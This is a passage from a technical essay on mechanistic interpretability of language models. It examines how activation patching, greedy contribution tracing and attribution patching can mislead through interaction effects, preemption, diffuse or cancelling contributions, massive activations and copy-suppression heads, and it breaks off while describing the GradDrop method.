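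The restoration effect is the change in Ψ along the side where the bypass has its counterfactual value, and the removal effect is the change along the opposite side. The two are equal if Ψ has the same slope on both sides. The interaction therefore depends on how the slope in the direction of δ_M changes as the bypass moves by δ_B, which is a matter of second derivatives. Integrating over the parallelogram gives

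interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖H‖

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ (its Hessian), and H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram. ‖δ_M‖ and ‖δ_B‖ are Euclidean lengths, and ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. The formula requires Ψ to be smooth, and the standard operations of models such as GPT-2 and Llama are smooth. The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either M or its bypass unaffected, or if their effects on the output add up.

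The product of the two distances explains why interaction is hard to detect when the prompts are similar. For example, an output might multiply two entries of the stream, one written by M and one by the other components. If both entries are 3 on the normal prompt, the output is 9.

| Entries on the counterfactual prompt | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Interaction |
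|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 and 2.9 | 9 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.41 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The two effects nearly agree with the similar prompt, so a researcher might conclude that M acts independently of the rest. But with the distant prompt, one effect is three times the other, even though the network is the same. Multiplication has a curvature of 1, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the similar prompt and 2 × 2 = 4 for the distant one. These values equal the interactions in the table.

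To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by their average removal effect and again by their average restoration effect. They compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. These are some of the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
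|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap places | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than (completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year) | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three different new names | 0.509 |

Agreement on a gender-bias task was in between, at 0.603. It was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with three new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

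The pattern fits the bound, but the bound concerns distances between activations, and the number of changed words is only a rough guide to those distances. Greater-Than, for example, changes just two digits and still has a low correlation. A rank correlation also gives heads with negligible effects as much weight as important ones, but here the rankings disagree at the top too. For IOI with three new names, none of the five heads with the largest removal effects is among the five with the largest restoration effects.

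A component that does the same thing on both prompts has no measurable effect in either direction, so choosing similar prompts does not solve the problem. A sentence with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so the components that detect repetition probably change little. One of the IOI circuit's four induction heads ranks second by removal effect when the comparison prompt uses three new names, but all four would drop out of the top 26 if it used swapped names. Close agreement between the two effects can therefore mean that the comparison has left out part of the mechanism.

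Artificial test models can be similarly reassuring. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is already known. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add up. A method that does well on these models may therefore not have been tested on interactions at all.

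### Producing an outcome and making a difference

Removal effects rest on one idea of causation, that a cause is something without which the outcome would have been different. Philosophers have long known that this idea gives strange results when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. This is called preemption, because Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though the bottle would have broken without it. If both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and either would have been enough, the case is called overdetermination, and the outcome does not depend on either throw alone.

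Hall (2004) concludes in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event produces another if it helps to bring the other about. Suzy's throw produced the shattering even though the shattering did not depend on it.

Hall illustrates preemption with a diagram of five neurons, each either on or off. Neuron c turns on d, and d turns on e. Neuron a would turn on b, which would also turn on e, but c suppresses b. In the normal run a and c are on, so d and e are on and b is off.

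A greedy trace correctly identifies the pathway in this run as c → d → e, because only d contributes to e and only c contributes to d. Yet the removal effect of c is zero, because switching off c stops the suppression of b, which then turns on e. Switching off d while leaving c on does turn off e, because b remains suppressed.

Another small network shows overdetermination. Neurons f and g both feed e, and either one is enough to turn it on. The last network shows what Hall calls double prevention, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. Neuron r turns on e, q suppresses e, and p suppresses q. In the normal run, p and r are on and q is off, but q would be on if p were off. The counterfactual run switches off a and c in the preemption network, f and g in the overdetermination network, and only p in the double-prevention network.

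| Case | Neuron | In the greedy trace? | Removal effect on e | Restoration effect on e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | c, which starts the process that turns on e | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Preemption | d, the next step in that process | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Preemption | a, which could have started the backup process | No | 0 | 1 |
| Overdetermination | f or g | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Double prevention | p, which keeps the suppressor off | No | 1 | 1 |

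The trace follows what was added to what in the actual run, which is close to production. It includes c, f and g, although removing any one of them changes nothing. It leaves out p because p acts only by keeping q at zero, and a neuron at zero contributes nothing. Yet e would be off without p. Restoration includes every neuron in the table, even neuron a, which played no part in turning on e. So neither direction of patching recovers the history of the run, and the trace does not recover what the output depends on.

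Contribution still only approximates production. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) discusses the theory that a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect. Mueller notes that Ferrando and Voita's tracing resembles this theory, but that their similarity scores do not guarantee a causally faithful subgraph. Nothing is strictly conserved in a transformer, either. For example, a large term can enter a sum that stays below a neuron's threshold, in which case none of it reaches the next layer through that neuron.

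Mueller's main argument is that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, which are common in neural networks. Mueller expects single ablations to reveal a preempting cause and miss only its backup. That holds if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, or if the ablation leaves the suppression in place, as it does for d. It does not hold for c or for Suzy's throw, where the backup takes over completely. Mueller recommends ablating a component and also activating it where it is normally inactive, to see whether the behaviour appears.

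It is less clear how often exact overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found examples of preemption but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several components with the same function often each add a little to the output, and in that case removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

Mueller also points out that dependence does not always carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, in the preemption network, e depends on d and d depends on c, but e does not depend on c. A chain of strong links in a trace therefore does not establish that its first component affects the output. Dependence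 does carry over when the middle variable lies on every path between the other two and the earlier variable can set it to any of its possible values. Single heads and neurons in a transformer will rarely meet these conditions, because so many parallel routes bypass them. The whole residual stream can act as such a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much.

Mueller still sees a use for local links. An earlier analysis of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a feature in layer 3 that helps to continue numbered lists, but its circuit did not show how the model computed that feature. Mueller reran the same method with the feature's own activation as the target instead of the next token. The new graph led from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The original circuit had omitted these steps because it kept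 only components with a large enough effect on the final output. Tracing backwards one step at a time can also recover such steps, but it includes others that make no difference to the answer.

### Criteria for a whole circuit

Researchers also test circuits as a whole, because single components can mislead in many ways. Wang and colleagues used three criteria to test the IOI circuit. Let N be the full network, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. The symbol ∖ means "without".

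- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the full network, so |F(N) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the network also respond alike to damage. For every set K of components in the circuit, |F(N∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every component v in it, there is some set K of other circuit components such that removing v after K changes the circuit's performance substantially.

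The overdetermination network shows why faithfulness is not enough. The circuit {f} is faithful because f can turn on e without g. But removing f changes the circuit's output to 0 while the network's stays at 1, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit {f, g} is both faithful and complete. It is also minimal, but we can see this only if K can contain other components, because removing f alone changes nothing, while removing it after g turns off e.

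By the same tests, the trace c → d → e in the preemption network is a correct history but not a full explanation. It is faithful when a and b take their counterfactual values. It is incomplete because switching off c turns off e in the circuit but not in the full network. In the double-prevention network, the trace contains only r and e. It is unfaithful because setting q to its counterfactual value turns on the suppressor, which turns off e.

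A full test of completeness is impractical for most real circuits. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a selection of subsets and also searched for ones that would expose large gaps. They found some, so the circuit is not complete by their definition.

Later work often expresses faithfulness as a fraction. *Slaying the Hydra* uses

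faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(N) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the performance with all candidate components patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than having every candidate patched. The paper pairs this with a measure of necessity, which divides the loss from patching the circuit itself by the loss from patching everything.

The two can diverge widely. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched groups of heads in GPT-2 small with values from IOI prompts containing three new names. Patching the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, and patching all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, so the circuit's faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or about 0.61. Patching only the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than patching every head.

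The explanation is again an interaction, this time between two groups of heads. If the effects of the groups added up, patching all heads would have caused a loss of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual loss was about 2.5 smaller. While the circuit is intact, the other heads help the model choose the right name, but once the circuit is patched, they push it towards the wrong one.

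## When does keeping the largest contributions work, and what is lost when an effect is spread out?

In some networks, contributions and effects are equal. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of activations, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the components do not influence one another. Replacing xᵢ with x′ᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the replacement value is zero, this change equals the contribution, wᵢxᵢ. The removal and restoration effects are also equal, because the components do not interact. Ranking by contribution then gives the same order as ranking by effect.

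Real networks are not this simple, but a greedy trace should still find the components that drive an output if five conditions roughly hold:

- Effects add up, so removing two components together costs as much as removing each separately.
- Large contributions do not cancel one another.
- A few components supply most of each sum.
- Later layers are nearly linear, so a change in a sum causes a proportional change in the output.
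- The trace measures contributions from a baseline that fits the question.

The baseline is easy to overlook because contributions are implicitly measured against zero. Suppose one component adds 10 to the logit difference on both the normal and the counterfactual prompt, while another adds 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The second component causes the entire drop in the logit difference from 12 to 10, but a trace with k = 1 keeps only the first. Subtracting each component's contribution on the counterfactual prompt before ranking would fix this.

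### How losses build up over many layers

Even if no contributions cancel, a trace drops some at every step, and the losses compound. We can limit the total loss for a simple network in which all contributions are non-negative, there are no biases (constants added to a neuron's input), and each neuron passes on a positive input unchanged. If the researcher keeps contributions that make up at least a fraction 1 − e of the input to every node in the trace, and sets the dropped ones to zero, the output keeps at least (1 − e)ᴸ of its original value, where L is the number of steps from the input to the output.

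The proof goes up through the layers. Let vⱼ be the value of node j in the full network and v̂ⱼ its value when only the kept contributions remain. At the input, v̂ⱼ = vⱼ. Now suppose that every kept node i in layer l − 1 has v̂ᵢ ≥ (1 − e)ˡ⁻¹ vᵢ. For a node j in layer l, summing over its kept inputs gives

v̂ⱼ = Σ wᵢⱼ v̂ᵢ ≥ (1 − e)ˡ⁻¹ Σ wᵢⱼ vᵢ ≥ (1 − e)ˡ⁻¹ (1 − e) vⱼ = (1 − e)ˡ vⱼ

The first inequality uses the assumption about layer l − 1. The second holds because the kept contributions make up at least 1 − e of the node's input. Repeating the argument up to layer L gives the result.

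Keeping 90% at each of 12 steps guarantees only 0.9¹² = 0.28 of the output. GPT-2 small has 24 steps if its attention layers and MLPs count separately, and keeping 99% at each step guarantees 0.99²⁴ = 0.79 of the output. To guarantee 90%, a trace would have to keep about 99.6% at every step.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual loss is usually smaller. The output falls to the limit only if the trace drops the full fraction e at every node and every route passes through all L steps. In a transformer, many contributions skip layers through the residual stream, so they go through fewer rounds of selection.

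The guarantee fails for some activation functions. If a neuron passes on only the part of its input above 4, and the input is 5, then keeping 80% of the input reduces the output from 1 to 0. A ceiling on the output is less of a problem. If the ceiling is 5 and the input is 7, keeping 80% of the input leaves 5.6, so the output is still 5. The guarantee holds for any activation function f that never decreases and satisfies f(cx) ≥ c·f(x) for non-negative x and every c between 0 and 1.

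Non-negative contributions also mean that adding a connection to the trace can never lower the output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bases its guarantees for automated circuit discovery on a similar property it calls circuit monotonicity. Language models do not have this property in general, because some components often raise an output while others lower it.

### Agreement with known circuits

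The main evidence that tracing can find the right components is that Ferrando and Voita's traces overlap with the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. Subtracting the results for sentences with three different names removed the generic heads, but it can also hide components that the task needs. For example, the previous-token heads belong to the published circuit but were important for both the IOI sentences and the three-name sentences.

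Ferrando and Voita repeated the test on Greater-Than, the task of completing a range of years. The heads that earlier researchers had found by patching were among the most important in the traces, but many other heads were important too. When Ferrando and Voita used the earlier researchers' counterfactual prompt, whose first year ends in "01", all the heads that mattered for the original prompt also mattered for the counterfactual. They argue that this is because the model still has to avoid "00" after "01". With a first year ending in "00", the heads known for the comparison became less important.

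Patching results depend on the chosen contrast, which Ferrando and Voita present as a weakness of the method. Their own subtraction depends on the contrast just as much. Tracing a single prompt avoids this dependence, but it cannot separate the heads that compare years from those that would be active in any similar sentence.

Traces for OPT-125m, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, looked similar on both tasks. Tracing was also about 100 times faster than ACDC, a standard patching algorithm for automated circuit discovery. Still, overlap with a list of known heads is a fairly weak test, because it does not check the connections between the heads or whether the traced subgraph could produce the right answer by itself.

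Some other behaviours are concentrated in few enough components to suit a greedy method. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), most heads had little or no effect on the model's answer when patched one at a time. Patching a handful of the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the behavioural effect, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. The experiment ranked heads by their measured effects, so it doesn't show that ranking them by contribution would have found the same heads.

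### A large step can lead to a small path

A greedy trace can miss the most important path even in a network that only adds. Suppose y = A + B, where A = 6 is the sum of six inputs worth 1 each, and B = 5 comes from a single input. With k = 1, the trace keeps A and then one of A's inputs, which contributes only 1 of the total 11, and misses the input that contributes 5.

Keeping a share of each sum instead of a fixed number of terms helps only if the share is high:

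| Share kept at each step | Components kept | Inputs kept | Part of the output carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | Three of A's six | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| 90% | A and B | All seven | 11 of 11 (100%) |

The 50% trace carries little more than the guaranteed minimum of 0.5² = 25% and still misses the largest input. The 90% trace includes that input, but only because it keeps the whole network. Scoring influence over the whole graph, as *Circuit Tracing* does, works better here because it gives B's input 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and each of A's inputs 0.09.

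In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested how much greedy selection loses in real models. They scored each connection by its estimated patching effect, then chose a circuit either greedily or by integer linear programming, which finds the connected subgraph with the highest total score for a given number of connections.

The optimal circuits had much higher total scores than the greedy ones, but they were not much more faithful to the full model. On validation data for six combinations of model and task, they matched the full model more closely than the greedy circuits in three cases and less closely in the other three. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the scores do not reflect the true importance of the connections well enough for a better search to produce more faithful circuits.

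The connections with the highest absolute scores may not join up, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top k connections. But the selection rule may matter little when comparing scoring methods. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared two scoring methods on the Greater-Than task, first with top-k selection and then with a greedy rule that keeps the circuit connected. The switch changed one method's lead in faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.13 in a normally trained model and from 0.56 to 0.54 in an adversarially trained one.

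All of these experiments scored each connection by its estimated effect on the final output. In the example above, the connection into B would score 5 and each connection into A would score only 1. A trace that compares only the terms of one sum at a time uses less information, so its losses could be larger than those measured in these experiments.

### Many small contributions

An effect can also be too spread out for any short list to capture. Suppose three components contribute 1 each and a thousand others contribute 0.01 each. The three largest then account for only 3 of the total 13, or 23% of the output, and a trace would need 873 components to reach 90%. Ablating components one at a time would not reveal the problem, because removing a small one changes the output by less than 0.1%.

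The small contributions may also be the ones that matter for the question being studied. If the three large contributions stay at 1 each on the counterfactual prompt and the thousand small ones fall to zero, the output drops from 13 to 3 entirely because of the small ones.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) found signs that effects are more spread out in larger models. Armstrong asked 22 models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He wrote the model's answer to the first question into the conversation in advance, as either "Yes" or "No". Changing that one word shifted the model's answer to the second question, and Armstrong measured how much of the shift passed through the ten highest-scoring attention heads.

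In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, these ten heads carried the entire shift. In models with 70–72 billion parameters, they carried 28–40% of it, still well above the −1% to 10% for ten random heads. Part of the decline may be because ten heads are about 3% of the heads in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. The number of heads cannot explain all of it, because ten heads also carried the entire shift in three base models with 4–8 billion parameters, but not in the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

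*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A fixed limit of 20 heads for one role had left out some of the relevant heads in a Llama model. After the researchers added the missing heads, the circuits in the two models they compared contained 107 and 111 heads, and reproduced the behaviour without the models' other heads.

### What counts as one component

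Whether an effect is spread out depends on the units being traced. If the thousand small contributors in the example above are neurons in one MLP, the MLP as a whole contributes 10 and is by far the largest term. A trace over whole layers would find the MLP but would not show how it works.

The result can also depend on whether small terms are added together before or after a threshold is applied. Ferrando and Voita drop every single-head term below the threshold before adding up the heads that link the same two token positions. If 12 heads each had an importance of 0.02, a threshold of 0.03 would remove all of them, even though their total is 0.24. Ferrando and Voita noticed no significant difference in their experiments, so such losses may be rare in practice.

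The same numbers can also look concentrated or spread out depending on the directions used to describe them. The vector (3, 4) has two similar entries, but along its own direction it is a single value of 5. Similarly, Armstrong found that ablating a single direction in the residual stream, across a band of layers, left at most 17% of the shift in any model, even where the top ten heads carried less than half of it. Ablating a random direction left 75–106% in the instruction-tuned models. The single direction captures the information that the first answer writes into the stream, which many different heads may read. A trace over heads would therefore have trouble with a pathway that is simple when described in other terms.

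Single neurons are another possible unit. Researchers have often assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful, and have trained sparse autoencoders to find better units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on a subject-verb agreement task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". For each kind of unit, they kept the k units with the highest attribution scores, set the others to their average values and measured how much of the logit difference remained.

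Arora and colleagues described the MLPs in two ways, by the activation of each neuron and by each entry of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Both describe the same computation, but the circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the MLP's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural units of computation. The entries of the output vector have no such special role. The neurons' scores were also more unequal, so a short list of neurons accounted for more of the total.

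With the best scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost the full behaviour, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. The neuron circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, contrary to the common assumption that neuron circuits are larger.

The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep just over 80% of the behaviour, so a few important neurons can still involve many pathways. The result shows that small sets of neurons exist for this task. But their scores estimate each neuron's effect through the rest of the network, and a trace that looks at one sum at a time might not find the same neurons.

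Neurons with high scores did not always have a visible effect, either. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers traced 257 neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups by their apparent meaning. Amplifying or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but doing the same to the sixth, which represented the idea of a state, did not.

Attention heads may not be natural units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple parts, trained so that as few as possible are needed on any given input. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads. Even attention to the previous token, which researchers usually assign to particular heads, was spread across several. Tracing single heads would divide such a part into several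 smaller contributions.

### Mapping every feature in one layer

Most studies trace only a few selected components, so they cannot show how widely effects spread. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) instead tested every active sparse autoencoder feature in layer 5 of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes as tokens. Kendiukhov set each of the 4,065 features to zero and measured the changes in features at layers 6, 11 and 17.

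This produced 1,393,850 connections above the chosen size and consistency thresholds, with a median of 284 per feature. Kendiukhov emphasises the 72 hub features (1.8%) with more than 1,000 connections each. But the published counts imply that these hubs account for only 6–7% of all connections, so keeping only the hubs would leave out more than 90% of the map. These percentages don't account for how much each connection matters to the model's output.

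An earlier study by Kendiukhov traced only 30 features, chosen because they matched known biology, and found 52,116 connections. The new total is 27 times as high, but the two numbers are hard to compare because the earlier study used 200 cells per feature and 12 later layers, while the new one used 20 cells and three layers. The kind of features the earlier study missed is more informative, since choosing features by their labels would have excluded eight of the 20 largest hubs, which matched no known biological process.

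Geneformer also violates the condition that effects add up, so summing the separate effects of related features would overstate their combined effect. When Kendiukhov ablated related features together, the combined effect was about 74% of that sum for pairs and 59% for groups of three. In most groups of three, the third feature added almost nothing once the other two were ablated.

### When the largest values are nearly constant

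Some of the largest numbers in a language model are almost useless for explaining why it gave a particular answer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values were this extreme. They always occurred in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

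Sun and colleagues replaced these values at the layer where they first appear with either zero or their average over 100 texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
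| Llama 2 7B | Average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

These values are among the most important in the model when measured against a baseline of zero, but they make practically no difference when measured against their average. They act like a bias, a constant that the model depends on for every input, so they cannot explain why it gives different answers to different prompts.

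Subtracting the average before ranking by size would not be enough to fix this. The largest value in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 and typically varies by 141 between texts, while ordinary values vary by about 0.3. That variation is hundreds of times larger than normal, yet removing it does no harm. Later components read the residual stream only after normalisation, which divides out most of a change in overall size. A useful ranking therefore has to depend on both how far a value is from its baseline and how strongly later layers respond to it.

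Massive activations can dominate a trace that scores each contribution by its closeness to the sum. Suppose the residual stream at the first token is (2000, 1) and an MLP adds (0, 2), which gives (2000, 3). The MLP supplied two-thirds of the second entry, but its importance under Ferrando and Voita's rule is 2/2003, or about 0.1%. Every threshold they used would remove the MLP's contribution.

This probably explains a pattern that Ferrando and Voita noticed in Llama 2 7B. At the first full stop in a text, the contributions of almost all attention heads and MLPs were near zero, except in the first and last few layers, so nearly everything seemed to pass straight through the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at this position, among others, and these activations persist through about the same middle layers.

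The low scores are partly right, because normalisation also shrinks the ordinary entries at these positions, so later components receive little of them. But a trace that leads to such a position ends at something the model writes for almost any input text. Arora and colleagues had a similar problem with 12 neurons that appeared in their circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons provided no information about the task.

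According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single entry in the input to one MLP switches on massive activations when its value passes a threshold. A trace that drops a little of that input could therefore lose the entire massive activation.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed that models can perform well without such extreme values. They trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that adding a normalisation step after each layer reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. In existing models such as Llama 2 7B, one or two early layers write the massive activations, and one or more of the last layers remove them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Both sets of values are enormous contributions to the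 final residual stream, but they nearly cancel out.

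## What happens when large contributions cancel?

When two large terms nearly cancel, both still rank at the top of a list ordered by size. Suppose an output is

y = 10u − 9u + 2v

with u = v = 1, so that y = 3. One component reads u and adds 10, another reads u and subtracts 9, and a third reads v and adds 2. With k = 1, a greedy trace keeps the component that adds 10 and goes back from there to u. But setting u to zero removes both large terms and lowers y by only 1, while setting v to zero lowers it by 2. The trace has led to the less important input. With k = 2 and a ranking by absolute value, it keeps both large terms and still misses v.

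Now suppose the second component reads a separate input, w, which also equals 1:

y = 10u − 9w + 2v

The three contributions and the output are the same as before, but this time the trace is right, because setting u to zero lowers y by 10.

| Input set to zero | Change in 10u − 9u + 2v | Change in 10u − 9w + 2v |
|---|---|---|
| u | −1 | −10 |
| v | −2 | −2 |
| w | Not present | +9 |

Ranking contributions by size therefore misleads about an input's effect when the cancelling terms both depend on that input. The first step of the trace is correct in both networks, because removing the component that adds 10 always lowers y by 10. The error comes from following one path back to u and ignoring the other. Both networks are linear, so interaction does not cause the error.

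Dropping negative terms is a separate mistake that distorts the output in both networks. The positive terms add up to 12, four times the actual output, whichever input the second component reads.

The published scoring rules fail here in different ways. Ferrando and Voita's closeness rule gives both large terms zero importance because each is further from 3 than zero is. It keeps only 2v, which identifies the right input in the first network but misses u in the second. Attribution graphs rank by absolute influence, which gives u a share of about 0.90 (19/21) in the first network and v only 0.10, although v has twice the effect. Summing each input's signed paths before ranking gives the correct values of 1 for u and 2 for v.

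### Heads that lower the right answer

Two heads in the IOI circuit, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues found them in the first step back from the logits. Patching the direct path from an important head to the logits usually lowered the logit difference, but patching the paths from these two heads raised it. To check that the heads lower the logits of the names they attend to, they passed names through each head's value and output matrices and flipped the sign of the result. The original name was then among the five highest logits 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

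Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues later measured how much harm the two heads do. Head 10.7 has a restoration effect of −1.61 and a removal effect of −1.25, and head 11.10 has effects of −0.85 and −0.83. A negative removal effect means that the logit difference rises when the head is patched. The two heads have the lowest values of all 144 heads on both measures. A trace that keeps only positive contributions therefore leaves out 10.7, the head whose removal changes the logit difference most.

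A head that lowers the right answer looks like a defect, but it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain the main job of head 10.7 in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
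3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

To test this account, McDougall and colleagues restricted the head to lowering the logits of tokens it attended to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. On a large sample of web text, the restricted head reproduced 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions. The head also makes the model less confident. Removing its direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues say the effect on confidence may be a side effect and not the reason the head developed.

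IOI resembles the first network above more than the second because some of the negative contribution depends on the positive one. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and head 10.7 responds to that prediction by lowering the logit again. Removing the name movers therefore also removes part of the suppression, which is one reason models partly recover from ablation.

Whether copy suppression helps or hurts depends on the word it suppresses. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) measured how strongly three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters prefer the correct name to a repeated one. In each fully trained model, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and picked the head whose replacement weakened this preference most. All three heads attended to the repeated name and lowered its logit. Suppression supports the correct answer here, whereas in IOI head 10.7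 lowers the correct name's logit.

Labelling a head by its effect in one task can therefore be misleading. Some researchers had concluded that heads like 10.7 favour facts by suppressing false statements in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) argues that 10.7 may suppress copying in general, including the copying of true statements. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which strengthening the fact-supporting heads of Pythia 1.4B never raised the share of factual answers above 20%. A signed trace of a prompt with a false statement would correctly show such a head supporting the fact, but not that the head might oppose it if the statement were true.

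### A group of heads that changes sign

The sign of a component's effect can also change within a single prompt, depending on what else is patched. For example, the heads outside the IOI circuit help while the circuit is intact but hurt once it is patched. The table gives the average drop in the logit difference for each combination.

| | Other 118 heads normal | Other 118 heads patched |
|---|---|---|
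| Circuit heads normal | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit heads patched | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Patching the other heads costs 1.44 in the top row but wins back 1.08 in the bottom row (the rounded figures in the table give 1.07). The difference between these two effects is the cross-interaction between the two groups:

3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 ≈ −2.52

GPT-2 small's average logit difference on such sentences is about 3.56, so after a drop of 4.75 the model prefers "John". Patching every head leaves it with almost no preference, as expected when no head carries information about which name was repeated. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, patching every head did less damage than patching the circuit, so the pattern is not caused by a few unusual sentences.

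The negative name movers belong to the circuit, so they are not responsible for the reversal in the bottom row. But their effects depend on other heads in a similar way. Ablating the S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm they both do, and the effect of 10.7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62. Ablating the three name movers changes the removal effect of 10.7 to +0.27, so the head now helps slightly. This makes sense for a head that lowers whatever the model is about to predict, because the model predicts "Mary" less often without the name movers.

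A greedy trace describes only the top left cell of the table, so it cannot show either of these reversals.

### Cancellation inside gradient estimates

Replacing contributions with estimated effects does not fully solve the problem. Attribution patching estimates the removal effect of a component M as

removal effect ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∂Y/∂M

where ∂Y/∂M is the slope of the output with respect to M's activation on the normal prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes, are enough to estimate the effect of every component. Patching each one separately can be impossibly slow. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

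The slope includes every path from the component to the output, with its sign, so it is correct for the first network above. It can be wrong when later layers are not linear. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the indirect part is estimated as −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is 0.1, one tenth of the true effect.

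Kramár and colleagues call such cases false negatives, and they designed a remedy called GradDrop. It works as follows for a model with L layers:

1. Run the model on the normal and counterfactual prompts and save the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer and compute the slopes again, treating that layer's output as fixed. This removes every path that passes through the layer.
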